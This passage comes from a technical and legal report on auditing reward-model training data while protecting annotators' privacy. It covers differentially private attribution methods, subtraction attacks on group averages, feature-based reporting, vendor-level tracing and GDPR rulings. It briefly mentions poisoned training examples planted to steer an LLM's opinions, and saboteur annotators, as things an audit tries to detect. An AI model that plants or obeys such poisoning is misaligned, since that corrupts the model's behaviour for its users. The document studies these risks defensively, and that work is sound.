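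The same cap limits the harm that one person can do. Panda and colleagues tested their method by planting poisoned examples that steered the opinions of Llama-3.1-8B. If a developer trains a reward model at $\varepsilon=0.1$ per annotator, an auditor can rule out any single saboteur as the main cause of a common fault without computing any attribution scores. But forty annotators together have $\varepsilon=4$, which raises the cap to 0.96. The cap can also be high for one prolific annotator if the guarantee covers only single items. At $\varepsilon=0.1$ per item, it is 0.998 for someone with 67 items, the median in Community Alignment.

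With a loose privacy budget, one record may have a large effect, which attribution may be able to detect. But a cap of 0.96 doesn't mean any record in the dataset comes near it.

### Adding noise to finished scores

The most obvious way to protect attribution scores is to compute them as usual and add random noise before anyone sees them. The amount of noise depends on the score's sensitivity. The noise is necessary even if each annotator sees only her own score.

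In the ten-comparison model, deleting one dissenter's choice raises the other dissenter's score from 0.5 to 1. At $\varepsilon=1$, Laplace noise, a standard kind, needs a standard deviation of 0.71 to hide a change of that size. This is larger than the 0.625 gap between a dissenting score and an agreeing one, so a single noisy score is a poor guide to whether the choice was dissenting or agreeing.

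More data makes the noise larger relative to the scores. With 10,000 comparisons split 8,000 to 2,000, the scores shrink to $-0.000125$ and $0.0005$, but the noise can't shrink with them because differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset, including one with only two dissenters.

In this model the sensitivity is at least finite. Fu and colleagues show that it has no limit in a neural network, because influence functions multiply each item's gradient by the inverse of the curvature, which can be close to zero. They measured the curvature of a small image network trained on handwritten digits and found that it was between $-0.01$ and $0.01$ in most directions. Dividing a gradient by 0.01 makes it 100 times as large, and dividing by a number closer to zero makes it larger still, so a record whose gradient lies along one of these flat directions can have a very large score.

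Damping, the small constant that auditors add to the curvature, doesn't solve the problem. Where the curvature is $-0.005$, a damping of 0.005 makes the sum zero, so the inverse doesn't exist. Some approximations, including DataInf, use a curvature that is never negative, so with damping of $\lambda$ the inverse can multiply a gradient by at most $1/\lambda$. But auditors typically choose $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.001 to keep the scores accurate, which allows a factor of 10 to 1,000. Noise large enough to cover this worst case would exceed the scores. The $\lambda$ that gives the most accurate scores is also rarely the one needed for privacy.

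An auditor can make the sensitivity finite by clipping the gradients, but the scores are so uneven that no clipping limit works well. Tight clipping suits the many items with scores near zero, but the few very influential items all end up at the limit and look alike. Clipping loosely enough to tell them apart requires noise matched to the larger range, which hides the other items' scores. DP-SGD can tolerate noise because training uses the sum of a batch of gradients, whereas here every score needs its own noise. Even with tight clipping, Fu and colleagues estimated a sensitivity larger than the average score.

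Shapley values don't depend on curvature but have a similar problem. Adding one record to a very small training set can change the model's accuracy a lot, and a Shapley value averages over small sets as well as large ones. Averaging over more sets doesn't reduce one record's effect, because each record belongs to half of all possible sets.

Fu and colleagues computed Shapley values for the images used to train a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They then changed the label of one image, recomputed the values, and divided the largest change by the average size of a value. The last column below converts their ratios into the standard deviation of Laplace noise at $\varepsilon=1$.

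| How the method samples training sets | Largest change, relative to the average value | Noise, relative to the average value |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets | Over 100 | Over 141 |
| Size first, uniformly, then a set | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| Records join in random order | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| The same, stopping early | 4.7 | 6.6 |
| Size fixed | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The figure for random sets probably includes a lot of sampling error, since this method covers the possible sets poorly and its values would differ between runs even if no label changed. The other figures are more likely to be too low, because they come from changing one label in one dataset, while DP has to cover the worst change in any dataset. Even in the best case here, the noise on a single value is larger than the average value.

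All of this concerns the release of one score, but an audit of 15,000 comparisons releases 15,000 scores, and each uses part of the privacy budget. With normally distributed noise and efficient accounting, the noise on each score has to grow with the square root of the number of scores, which here is about 122-fold. Auditing a different behaviour afterwards uses more of the budget.

### Scoring with a privately trained model

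The alternative is to add the noise during training and compute the scores from the result. TracIn suits this approach because it computes an item's score from only the saved checkpoints, the validation comparisons and the item itself. DP-SGD's guarantee covers all the checkpoints, so they already protect everyone else's data, and an annotator already knows her own items. The developer can therefore give each annotator her own scores for any number of target behaviours without using more of the privacy budget. Annotators who pool their scores still learn no more about someone outside the group than $\varepsilon$ allows.

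This works only if the validation comparisons are public, because scores can expose them too. A developer who uses TracIn also has to count every checkpoint as released, and so can't claim the smaller $\varepsilon$ that some newer accounting methods give when only the final model is published.

Influence functions and TRAK don't qualify, because they need a curvature matrix or a similar correction computed from everyone's raw items, which uses the private data again. Fu and colleagues suggest computing the curvature from public data instead, but nobody knows whether it would match the private curvature closely enough to score unusual items correctly.

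To test how accurate the scores would be, Fu and colleagues trained an image network with about 600,000 weights on CIFAR-10. For each test image in a random sample, they listed the 100 training images with the highest TracIn scores, then compared the lists from models trained with and without noise. They also tested in-run Data Shapley, a relative of TracIn that corrects for interactions between items in the same batch. They computed this correction from the noisy weight updates instead of raw gradients, which preserved the privacy guarantee.

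| $\varepsilon$ | Shared top-100 images, TracIn | Shared top-100 images, in-run Data Shapley |
|---|---|---|
| 68 | 52% | 39% |
| 7 | 46% | 41% |
| 4 | 47% | 41% |

An overlap of 47% is far above chance, since two random lists of 100 from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would usually share none. But if an auditor published a list of the 100 items behind a behaviour, more than half of the list would have been different without the noise.

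The noise may not cause the whole difference. The noise in each training step was five times as large at $\varepsilon=4$ as at $\varepsilon=68$, yet the overlap barely changed. Panda and colleagues found that TracIn's lists also vary between ordinary training runs. Comparing two noise-free models trained with different seeds would show how much of the mismatch is ordinary instability, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

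DP training reduced the detection of wrong labels much less. Fu and colleagues changed 10% of the labels and ranked the images by self-influence, each image's effect on its own loss. Without noise, the ranking separated wrong labels from right ones very well. With DP training, the separation was only slightly worse, and the amount of noise made little difference.

The ten-comparison model suggests why. If noise pushed the weight down from 1.39 to 1.0, the size of the dissenting gradients would fall from 0.8 to 0.73 and that of the agreeing gradients would rise from 0.2 to 0.27, leaving the two groups still far apart. A model only has to learn the general pattern to find labels that contradict it, and DP leaves that pattern largely intact, whereas a top-100 list depends on much finer differences between items.

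### Why a full list is still exposed

Publishing every item's score is still unsafe. The noisy checkpoints protect every annotator except the one whose item is being scored, because her score uses her item's raw gradient. The sign of that gradient reveals her choice, however noisy the model's weights are. The wrong-label test depends on the same raw gradients, and a table of its results would show which annotators made the choices that contradict the model.

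To protect the full list, the auditor would have to add noise to every score, which brings back the problems of sensitivity and repeated release. According to Fu and colleagues, no existing method does this efficiently.

In randomized response, software randomly flips some of the choices before anyone stores them. Every score then depends only on the flipped data, so the auditor can publish the whole list without weakening the protection of the true choices. But the flips make the search for wrong labels much less useful. In the random sample that Min and colleagues had people review, 13% of the labels were wrong. After randomized response at $\varepsilon=1$, about 33% would be wrong, and the software would have caused 71% of those errors, so even a perfect detector would mostly flag people whose answers the software had changed.

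### Scores designed for privacy

Some researchers have instead changed what a score measures, so that one record can't affect it much. Wang and colleagues began with KNN-Shapley, the nearest-neighbour score that their membership attack exploited. With two classes, one record can change another's score by at least 0.25, while a typical score in a dataset of 100,000 is around 0.00001. This happens because the number of neighbours is fixed, so adding a close neighbour pushes another record out of the vote.

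Their replacement, Threshold KNN-Shapley, lets every training record within a fixed distance of the validation record vote. A record's score then depends on only three facts about the other data:

1. how many records there are;
2. how many are within the distance;
3. how many of those have the right label.

Adding or removing one person changes each count by at most one, so the three counts have a combined sensitivity of $\sqrt3\approx1.7$. The server adds noise to the counts, rounds them and calculates the score. For one validation record, at $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, the usual formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 7.5, which has little effect on a count of 1,000 neighbours but is larger than a count of five.

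The server can use the same noisy counts for everyone's scores, so scoring more people doesn't use more of the privacy budget. Pooling scores doesn't weaken the privacy protection of anyone outside the group. Adding validation records does use more of the budget, because the neighbours of each record must be counted separately. To reduce this use, Wang and colleagues computed the scores from random samples of 1% of the data, which makes it less likely that any one person's record is used.

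They tested the method by flipping 10% of the labels and measuring how well low scores identified the flipped ones. The figures below are AUCs at $\varepsilon=0.1$. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | Threshold method, no noise | Threshold method, private | KNN-Shapley, private, with sampling | KNN-Shapley, private, without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2dPlanes | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
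| Phoneme | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| CPU | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

The private threshold method lost at most four points. The fairest comparison is with KNN-Shapley using the same sampling, which did better than chance but took about 30 times as long as it did without sampling. On a separate task, the private threshold method scored only 0.65 to 0.81 at finding records whose features the researchers had corrupted. The membership attack's score fell to about 0.5 at both privacy budgets tested, 0.5 and 1.

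The main limitation for a reward model audit is that these scores measure how useful a record is to a nearest-neighbour vote and don't describe the reward model. An auditor could represent each comparison by the difference between its two responses and use the vote to find choices that conflict with similar ones. This might identify careless work, but it couldn't show why a particular reward model prefers flattery. The method also needs a public model to turn text into numbers, a trusted server for the raw data, and validation records that need no protection. It is safe to give people their own scores, but not to publish the whole list.

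Zhou and colleagues keep the trained model and change the noise. Data Shapley and similar methods test a contributor's data many times, reusing the contributor's gradient each time. For a fixed privacy budget, 1,000 tests need noise with 1,000 times the variance needed for one test. Because the loss is curved, this noise causes an error that grows with the square of the noise. The variance of that error becomes about a million times as large, and averaging over 1,000 tests only divides it by 1,000, so running more tests makes the scores worse.

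To reduce the noise, they average each new noisy gradient with the same contributor's earlier ones, which cancels much of it. Reusing gradients that are already private doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The average is slightly out of date because the earlier gradients came from different models. The method can also discard the early tests, when there were few gradients to average.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues changed 30% of the labels of 800 handwritten digits and scored the images with Banzhaf values, a variant of Shapley values that gives all subsets equal weight. The AUC for finding the changed labels was 0.985 without differential privacy and 0.532 with independent noise at $\varepsilon=1$. Averaging the gradients raised the second figure to 0.616, and discarding the first 90% of the tests raised it to 0.827.

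In another of their experiments, they valued 100 contributors with 32 CIFAR-10 images each, which is closer to scoring annotators. Compared with no privacy, independent noise reduced the AUC by 0.18 and averaged noise reduced it by only 0.03. The method must store a gradient for every contributor, which would be practical for the 115 annotators of HH-RLHF. Their gradients would take about 18 GB if each were 160 MB, the size of those Min and colleagues computed. Contributors can add the noise themselves before sharing a gradient, so they don't have to trust a server, but a developer who already stores the annotators' choices gains little from this.

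In *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*, Watson, Yang and colleagues (2022) use a layered method that samples mostly small sets of records, because extra data brings diminishing returns. If adding one record to a set of $m$ records changes the loss by at most a constant divided by $m$, large sets contribute little to a Shapley value. Each score uses only a small part of the data, so any particular person's record probably isn't involved, and less noise is needed to protect it.

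With logistic regression at $\varepsilon=1$, the rank correlation between noisy and noise-free scores was 0.89 on a diabetes dataset and 0.61 on the Adult income dataset. Removing the records with the highest noisy scores also reduced accuracy more than removing random records. But the correlations use the layered method's own noise-free scores, so they don't show how close either set is to the exact Shapley values. The privacy guarantee covers only one released score. Under the simplest accounting, the guarantee against a group that pooled 1,000 scores would weaken to $\varepsilon=1{,}000$.

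The assumption of diminishing returns is a more serious obstacle. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't extend to neural networks. Wang and colleagues object that nobody can verify the assumption for such models, and doubt that it holds even for logistic regression trained by stochastic gradient descent. If the assumption fails, the noise may be too small, and the stated $\varepsilon$ is wrong.

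A different definition of value could reduce the leak before any noise is added. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (Ghorbani, Kim and Zou, 2020) defines a record's value as its average Shapley value over many datasets drawn from the same population. For a dissenter in the ten-comparison model, this average would reveal only how common her view is in the population, not whether anyone else in the group shared it. Ghorbani and colleagues didn't design this for privacy, though, and an auditor who estimated the averages from real annotators' choices would still need to add noise.

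### What an auditor could still do

Differential privacy does the least harm to tasks that need only a rough ordering. An auditor deciding which labels to recheck can use a noisy ranking, since a person will look at each item before anyone acts on it. The evidence for this is fairly consistent across private training, threshold scores and averaged noise.

Differential privacy does not preserve the exact list of the most influential items or their numerical scores. Anyone who paid or dismissed annotators based on their position on a list made with differential privacy would be acting partly on random noise.

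DP training also makes it hard to study faults caused by a few unusual items, because it suppresses their effect. A developer might use an ordinary reward model in production and train a private copy only for the audit, but the attribution scores would then describe the copy. The fault might not appear in the copy at all, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that no small group of items was responsible.

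These experiments used images, tables of numbers and some short texts, and none used a reward model. Their models were much smaller than a typical reward model, and size probably matters, because Zhou and colleagues relaxed the budget to $\varepsilon=10$ for their largest image network after stricter privacy had degraded the results. The easiest reward model to start with would be the one Cho and Sun trained privately, which has a single trainable layer. Researchers could plant the length bias Min and colleagues used and measure how far the AUC falls below 0.80 at each value of $\varepsilon$.

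## Choosing what to report and who may query it

An auditor who wants to know why a reward model favours long answers needs the prompts, the responses, the annotators' choices and the attribution scores. The annotators' ages, the time stamps and the vendor's reason for recruiting each person don't help answer that question, and any of them could help someone identify an annotator. Leaving them out doesn't reduce accuracy, unlike adding noise for differential privacy.

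### What goes into the audit file

The most useful column to drop is usually the annotator ID. In draft guidelines on anonymisation, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) warns that longer records are more likely to be unique. It treats all the data about one person as a single record, even if they span many rows. By that definition, an annotator's ID links all her feedback into one long record. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) modelled the preferences of 200 Community Alignment annotators separately, using a median of 225 pairs of responses for each. Without the IDs, those records would be split into single comparisons, which reveal little about any annotator.

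An auditor needs the IDs to compute annotator-level scores later and the dates to check whether quality fell after the instructions changed. A coarser field is often enough, such as the week instead of the second. But dropping fields doesn't protect annotators if a reader can recover the removed data. Anyone with the public PRISM dataset could look up a conversation by its text and find the survey profile that the auditor had removed.

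When an audit does need annotator codes, someone other than the auditor should hold the key that connects them to names, so that a leaked audit file does not directly identify anyone. The EDPB (2025) describes a similar arrangement for medical research, in which a trust centre holds the means of matching pseudonyms to people, and research groups see only coded data inside a secure system. With this arrangement, an auditor who has a question about an annotator's choice must send it to the annotator through the key holder.

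The vendor is the obvious choice to hold the key that links codes to annotators' names, because it already knows the names. But if the vendor also receives a table of coded scores, it can link each score to a named annotator. Codes computed from worker IDs with a public formula don't keep scores separate from identities either, because anyone with a list of worker IDs can repeat the calculation.

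The key holder should issue new codes for every audit. ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation*, a guide to the EDPB's advice, notes that coding data differently for each outside recipient limits the damage if one of them is breached. New codes also stop readers from matching annotators across reports. Suppose two audits each list three unusual choices under every code, and only a tenth of annotators made each choice. One list gives about 10 bits of information about a person, less than the 14.3 needed to single out one annotator in 20,000. If the codes stay the same, a reader can join the two lists and get about 20 bits.

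New annotator codes don't help if both reports print the same item or the exact number of items per person, because a reader can use either to match the old codes to the new ones. New codes also prevent the auditor from checking whether coaching improved someone's work between audits, unless the key holder matches the codes.

Written rationales are hard to anonymize. Withholding them hides the annotator's style and anything she wrote about herself, but the auditor then can't easily tell a careless choice from a considered one. Paraphrasing them with a language model hides style better than facts, so a specialist who mentions running drug trials in Leeds would still be easy to identify. A reason from a short fixed list, such as "factual error" or "wrong tone", is often enough for the report, though an option like "offends my religion" can still reveal something personal.

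### When an average gives one person away

Suppose an auditor reports average scores only for groups of at least ten annotators. One group has twelve members and a mean score of 0.30. Then one annotator leaves, and the next report gives a mean of 0.25 for the other eleven. Both groups are large enough to report, but a reader who has both reports can subtract:

$$12\times0.30-11\times0.25=3.60-2.75=0.85$$

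Her former colleagues know who left, so they now know her score.

The result is exact only if the other eleven scores stayed the same. If the developer retrained the model without her items, the others' scores would have shifted, and 0.85 would be an estimate. Rounding also makes the result less precise. If the auditor rounded both means to two decimal places, her score could be anywhere from about 0.74 to 0.96. With one decimal place, the uncertainty would be ±1.15, more than the score itself. A more reliable rule is to fix each group's membership and publish a new average only after several people have left. If five leave together, subtraction gives only their average.

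Hiding small categories has the same weakness. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) gives the example of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. A reader can work out that the remaining conversation shows high frustration, even if the report leaves that category out.

A minimum group size also gives little privacy when one person did most of the group's work. If she made 90% of the comparisons, an average over comparisons is close to her own average, so the auditor should give each person equal weight. No minimum size can hide a unanimous view, because if all twelve annotators in a group preferred the answers hostile to immigration, the group's result reveals what each of them chose.

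A minimum group size can hide problems that come from small groups. If each group must have at least ten annotators, the 115 annotators of HH-RLHF can form at most eleven separate groups. The report would omit a language with only three annotators, even if those three had caused the problem.

### Limiting queries and keeping the data in place

A user of a query tool can work out one annotator's value without waiting for anyone to leave, by asking for the average of twelve people, then of eleven of them, and subtracting. This takes two queries, so a limit of 100 queries wouldn't prevent it, although it would hinder attacks that need many more, such as the reconstruction of training records by Shokri and colleagues. To prevent subtraction, the tool has to compare each request with earlier ones and refuse groups that differ by only a few people.

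Logging helps reviewers notice such requests afterwards, but two users could split the requests between them. The log also needs protection, because a history of searches for annotators with a certain opinion shows where to look for those annotators.

Query limits hurt honest auditors too, because they need to try several validation sets. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic handled a similar problem when it let teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR study Claude usage. The teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public dataset of chats, and Anthropic then ran the final versions on about 250,000 private conversations per team. An auditor could likewise practise on a public preference dataset and run only a few final queries on the private one. The two datasets have to be similar, though. WildChat contains more casual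 and creative use than the Claude conversations, and some questions that worked on it produced misleading categories on them.

The outside teams never saw a private conversation. A language model answered their questions about each one, and the teams received counts and short descriptions of groups above a minimum size. Anthropic's staff read every description before releasing it. Outsiders therefore cannot copy or leak the raw data, but Anthropic found the process slow and expensive, and mistakes were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. Anthropic withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected that bad phrasing had made them misleading.

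An auditor of a reward model can't easily do without reading the items. In the study by Min and colleagues, reviewers had to read them to find that many of the worst-ranked comparisons had correct labels. It would be better for auditors to read the items on the developer's machines, with annotator codes removed, and take away only results that someone has checked. Even then, they could remember a striking rationale.

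The developer could also use its checks to suppress bad news. Anthropic's agreements limited its review to user privacy, information that could help with misuse, confidential information and accuracy. An outside auditor would want limits like these, with a narrow definition of "confidential".

Results that pass such checks can still leak private information. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users from the released results, and they identified none. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) argue that this audit assumed too weak an attacker. They attacked a local copy of the tool that produced those results. The tool removes personal details, groups similar chats, drops small groups and has a language model check the summaries for privacy. By adding their own chats, they extracted the medical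 history from up to 65% of synthetic target chats, with nearly 100% precision.

Anthropic considers this attack impractical against its real system, because an attacker wouldn't know the study's questions or dates in advance, and the planted chats would have to be selected at random from an enormous number of chats. That is a reasonable defence for Claude's users, but a much weaker one for annotators, because their job is to add items to the dataset. The dataset is also far smaller, and an audit may use all of it. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on a minimum group size and an automated privacy check, even together, if the people who supplied the data can read the report.

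### Reporting features instead of items

Many audit questions concern what the feedback rewards, and the answer doesn't have to mention any particular item. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, find the features of responses that predict annotators' choices:

1. They convert both responses in each pair to numerical vectors and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network, learns to express these differences with 32 features, using about four for each pair.
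2. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't match the feature's values.
3. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects the choice between responses of equal length.

For feature $j$, the regression is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma \ell)$$

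where $z_j$ is how much more of the feature response $A$ has, $\ell$ is the difference in word count, and $\beta_j$ is the strength of the preference.

In data from LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two models' responses, refusing a request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a reward model on the modified data. This raised accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%, without harming the model's other abilities. They made this improvement without computing attribution scores or knowing who had voted.

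A feature report is enough when the auditor wants to know what the feedback as a whole rewards. But it describes the labels, so the auditor still has to test whether a given reward model learned the same preference. It can also miss a lot: across seven datasets, the features captured on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A handful of mislabelled or sabotaged comparisons probably wouldn't form a feature, so finding them takes item-level tracing. A feature report may well be better for finding a fault spread thinly over the whole dataset, like the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues studied.

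Feature descriptions can mislead readers about the annotators. In Community Alignment, responses that emphasised environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. The examples suggest this was because sustainability had little to do with the prompts. One user, for instance, had asked what to wear to a formal event and got advice about thrift shops. Without such examples, a reader could infer that the annotators were hostile to environmentalism, even though 75% of them place themselves in the political centre or on the left. A report therefore needs examples, but the auditor can invent them instead of quoting annotators' items.

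The privacy risk comes back when the same method describes individuals. Community Alignment links each annotator's choices, so Movva and colleagues could also estimate a separate coefficient for each annotator $a$:

$$\beta_{j,a}\sim\mathcal N(\beta_j,\tau_j^2)$$

Here $\tau_j$ measures how much annotators disagree about the feature. They disagreed most about paragraphs versus bullet points, where $\beta_j=-0.37$ and $\tau_j=0.42$. Most preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. An auditor can publish that percentage without exposing any individual annotator.

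The auditor should publish $\beta_j$ and $\tau_j$ but keep every individual coefficient $\beta_{j,a}$ inside the controlled environment, because a table of individual coefficients would be a profile of each worker. Movva and colleagues estimated each person's paragraph coefficient from between one and 16 of their conversations. Using it improved predictions of that person's other choices by at most 1.1%, so one coefficient reveals little. But other features concern spirituality or the environment, and the preferences for both varied significantly with annotators' politics. Even the preference for paragraphs varied with age, gender and education. Such group differences may reveal little about one person, but a row of coefficients could still help someone recognise the same annotator in another dataset.

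### Tracing a fault to a vendor

An auditor may need to know which vendor's data caused a fault, but nothing about the vendor's individual annotators. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) addresses a related problem in federated learning, where several organisations, called clients, train a shared model. Each client trains on its own records and sends a server only the resulting change to the model's weights. Secure aggregation hides even these individual updates, so the server sees only their sum for a group of clients.

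FedAttr is designed to find clients who trained on documents that their licence didn't allow. The documents' owner has marked them with a watermark, a hidden pattern that a model picks up in training. For each client $i$, the server requests sums for $M$ random groups that include the client and $M$ random groups that don't, then subtracts the averages:

$$\hat\Delta_i=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}S(U_m)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}S(V_m)$$

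Each $U_m$ contains client $i$ and $N$ others, each $V_m$ contains $N$ clients other than $i$, and $S$ is the sum of a group's updates. The other clients' updates cancel out on average, leaving an estimate of client $i$'s update. The same subtraction exposed the departing annotator, but here it is deliberate. The documents' owner adds the estimate to the current shared model and measures how much the watermark signal grows. Combining these measurements over several rounds of training separates the guilty clients from the innocent ones.

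FedAttr correctly identified the three clients out of ten that had used watermarked documents, and flagged no others. It compared groups of six clients with groups of five, and made 500 queries over five rounds. When the clients' data differed sharply, it identified only 67% of the clients that had used watermarked documents, but training for ten rounds instead of five raised this to 100%.

The privacy proof covers only what one estimate reveals about a client's update in one round, and it assumes that all clients have similar data. But 500 queries over five rounds give the server 100 sums per round, with only ten unknown updates, so a curious server could almost certainly solve for every update exactly.

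With this method, annotators' records would never leave the labelling vendor, and a score for a vendor with hundreds of annotators reveals little about any of them. But the method needs enough vendors to hide one among the others. HelpSteer3 had two, while FedAttr requires at least three clients, and with three, the "group" without the target is a single client. Vendors also specialise, as Translated did in multilingual work, and FedAttr performs worst on the uneven data this creates. A preference for long answers is also harder to trace than a watermark, because it probably appears in every vendor's data.

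A developer that already holds the feedback doesn't need secure aggregation. It can retrain the model without each vendor, which takes four runs for four vendors. FedAttr might suit a project where a dozen or more organisations, such as hospitals, can't share their annotators' records, provided that the protocol allows far fewer queries. Zhang, Guo and Huang warn that others could repurpose FedAttr to profile clients. Profiling would be its only function if each client were a single annotator.

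### Matching the output to the question

The outputs below are what should leave the controlled environment, or reach the person who has to act on them.

| Audit question | Least revealing output that answers it |
|---|---|
| What does the feedback reward? | Features and their average effects across the dataset, with invented examples |
| Did a certain kind of comparison cause the fault? | The change in behaviour after retraining without those comparisons, and how many there were |
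| Which labels should someone recheck? | The prompts and responses in random order, without codes, scores, rationales or the original choices |
| Did one vendor's data cause the fault? | The change in behaviour after retraining without each vendor |
| Do annotators disagree about a feature? | The spread of preferences, or the percentage on each side |
| Do a few people account for most of the effect? | The combined share of the ten most influential annotators, without codes or items |
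| Does a particular annotator need clearer instructions? | A few of that person's items, sent through the key holder to a trainer with no say over pay or future work |

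## Legal duties and working conditions that govern annotator data

An auditor who receives feedback without names may still have to follow data protection law. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. An annotator's right to see her attribution score or have her feedback deleted depends on whether the developer's records meet that definition.

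### Choices and scores as personal data

In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that a trainee accountant's marked exam script was his personal data. Nowak had failed the same exam four times and asked the accountants' institute in Ireland for all the data it held on him. The institute sent 17 documents but withheld the script, saying it wasn't personal data. The court held that personal data can include opinions and assessments, and that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. The examiner's comments related to Nowak because they assessed his work, and they also related to the examiner.

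An annotator who judges two responses is like the examiner in Nowak. Once an auditor calculates how much her choices distorted a reward model, she is also like Nowak, the exam candidate, because the score assesses her work and could affect her income. The score is therefore very likely to be personal data if anyone can connect it to her.

A developer could use the same ruling to make a counterargument about the choices themselves. The court contrasted an exam, which measures a particular person, with a representative survey, which collects information independent of the individual respondent. The developer could say that it collects comparisons to learn which response is better, and that who answered doesn't matter to it.

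A 2025 ruling, EDPS v SRB, makes this argument much weaker. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had invited former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should get compensation. As the lawyer Burton recounts in *Rethinking Personal Data*, the SRB received more than 23,000 comments, gave each one a code, and sent 1,104 to the consultancy Deloitte without names or the key to the codes. Some commenters complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, that nobody had told them about Deloitte. According to the court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), personal opinions are "necessarily closely linked" to the people who hold them, so the EDPS didn't have to examine the comments' purpose or effect.

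Those comments were written text, like annotators' rationales. No EU court seems to have ruled on a bare choice between two responses. An annotator who answers "Which answer do you prefer?" is clearly giving an opinion, while one who answers "Which answer gets the sum right?" arguably isn't. But a developer who uses the answers to rate the annotator can't rely on this distinction, because that use links the answers to her.

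One score can also be personal data about several people, because a dissenter's score can reveal that someone else made the same choice.

### Who could identify the annotator

The coded comments remained personal data for the SRB because it had the key, but they might not have been personal data for Deloitte. Under the full ruling, which the legal database Lexploria reproduces, coded data can be non-personal for a recipient only if the recipient can neither undo the coding nor identify people in other ways, such as by cross-checking with other information. A method of identification doesn't count if the law prohibits it or if it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

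| Who holds the feedback | What they could use to identify annotators | Is it personal data for them? |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Names and payment records | Yes |
| Developer with codes only | A legal right to get names from the vendor | Yes, if it has such a right |
| Outside auditor without the key | Rationales, time stamps, public datasets, web search | Depends on what the file contains |
| Readers of a public release | Anything they remember or can look up | Yes, for readers who could realistically identify someone |

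An auditor who receives only annotators' choices, with the annotators identified by new codes, has a good argument that the GDPR doesn't apply to the audit. Written rationales weaken that argument because the court considers the technology available at the time, and language models can now trace some anonymous text to its author quickly and cheaply. A contract that forbids identification helps but may not be enough, because the court referred to identification prohibited by law.

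The court's reasoning assumed that Deloitte had some independence, so Burton also questions whether the result would be the same for a processor, a company that handles data only on a client's instructions. Many outside auditors may be processors.

The developer is responsible for sending the file, whether or not the data count as personal data in the auditor's hands. If the auditor is in a country whose privacy laws the EU hasn't approved as adequate, the developer needs a safeguard such as standard contract terms. Burton points out that an American recipient may see no reason to accept those terms for data it considers anonymous.

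The CJEU sent the case back to a lower court, but the parties then withdrew it, as dig.watch reports in *SRB GDPR case withdrawn from EU court*. As a result, no court decided whether Deloitte could have identified anyone.

The definition of personal data could still change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Under it, data would not count as personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. The EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject this change. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the member states agreed in October 2026 to keep the existing definition and add a provision on pseudonymisation standards. Negotiations on the final text cannot start until the European Parliament settles its position, so the existing definition still applies.

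### Whether the trained model is anonymous

A reward model may still contain personal data after its developer deletes the feedback used to train it. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board advises regulators to treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract that data from the model's weights or obtain it through queries, even by accident. Regulators have to consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

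The opinion lists membership inference, attribute inference and reconstruction among the attacks to test. The results of a membership test on a reward model can therefore serve as legal evidence, and a developer who never ran one will find it hard to show that the model is anonymous. A successful attack doesn't automatically prove that the model isn't anonymous. Someone who learns that a comparison about JavaScript was in the training data learns nothing about a person unless they can connect the comparison to its annotator.

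The argument that a model is anonymous is weakest when the model takes an annotator's code as input, as some of Orlikowski and colleagues' models do. Anyone with the key linking codes to names could use such a model to predict how a named person would judge a new text. Stored gradients need their own assessment because they aren't part of the model. They are no more anonymous than the feedback, because their signs reveal each choice.

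### Telling annotators what the data are for

When a developer collects feedback from annotators, the GDPR requires it to tell them what the feedback is for and who will receive it. In the SRB case, the CJEU held that this duty depends on whether the organisation collecting the data can identify people when it collects the data. The SRB therefore had to tell commenters about recipients like Deloitte, even if Deloitte could never identify anyone. Likewise, a developer should tell annotators about outside auditors before they submit their first comparison, because pseudonymising the data later does not correct a notice that omitted the auditors.

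A new use of the data also has to be compatible with the purpose for which it was collected. Finding out why a reward model favours long answers is close to the purpose of collecting feedback. Using the same attribution scores to decide whose contract to renew is much further from it, and an annotator told that her work would "improve our models" would have little reason to expect that use.

Consent is a poor legal basis for either use. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and the EDPB considers that unlikely when an employer asks an employee, who may fear the consequences of refusing. Many annotators are contractors, but those who depend on a vendor for work are not much freer to refuse. Annotators could also withdraw their consent during the audit.

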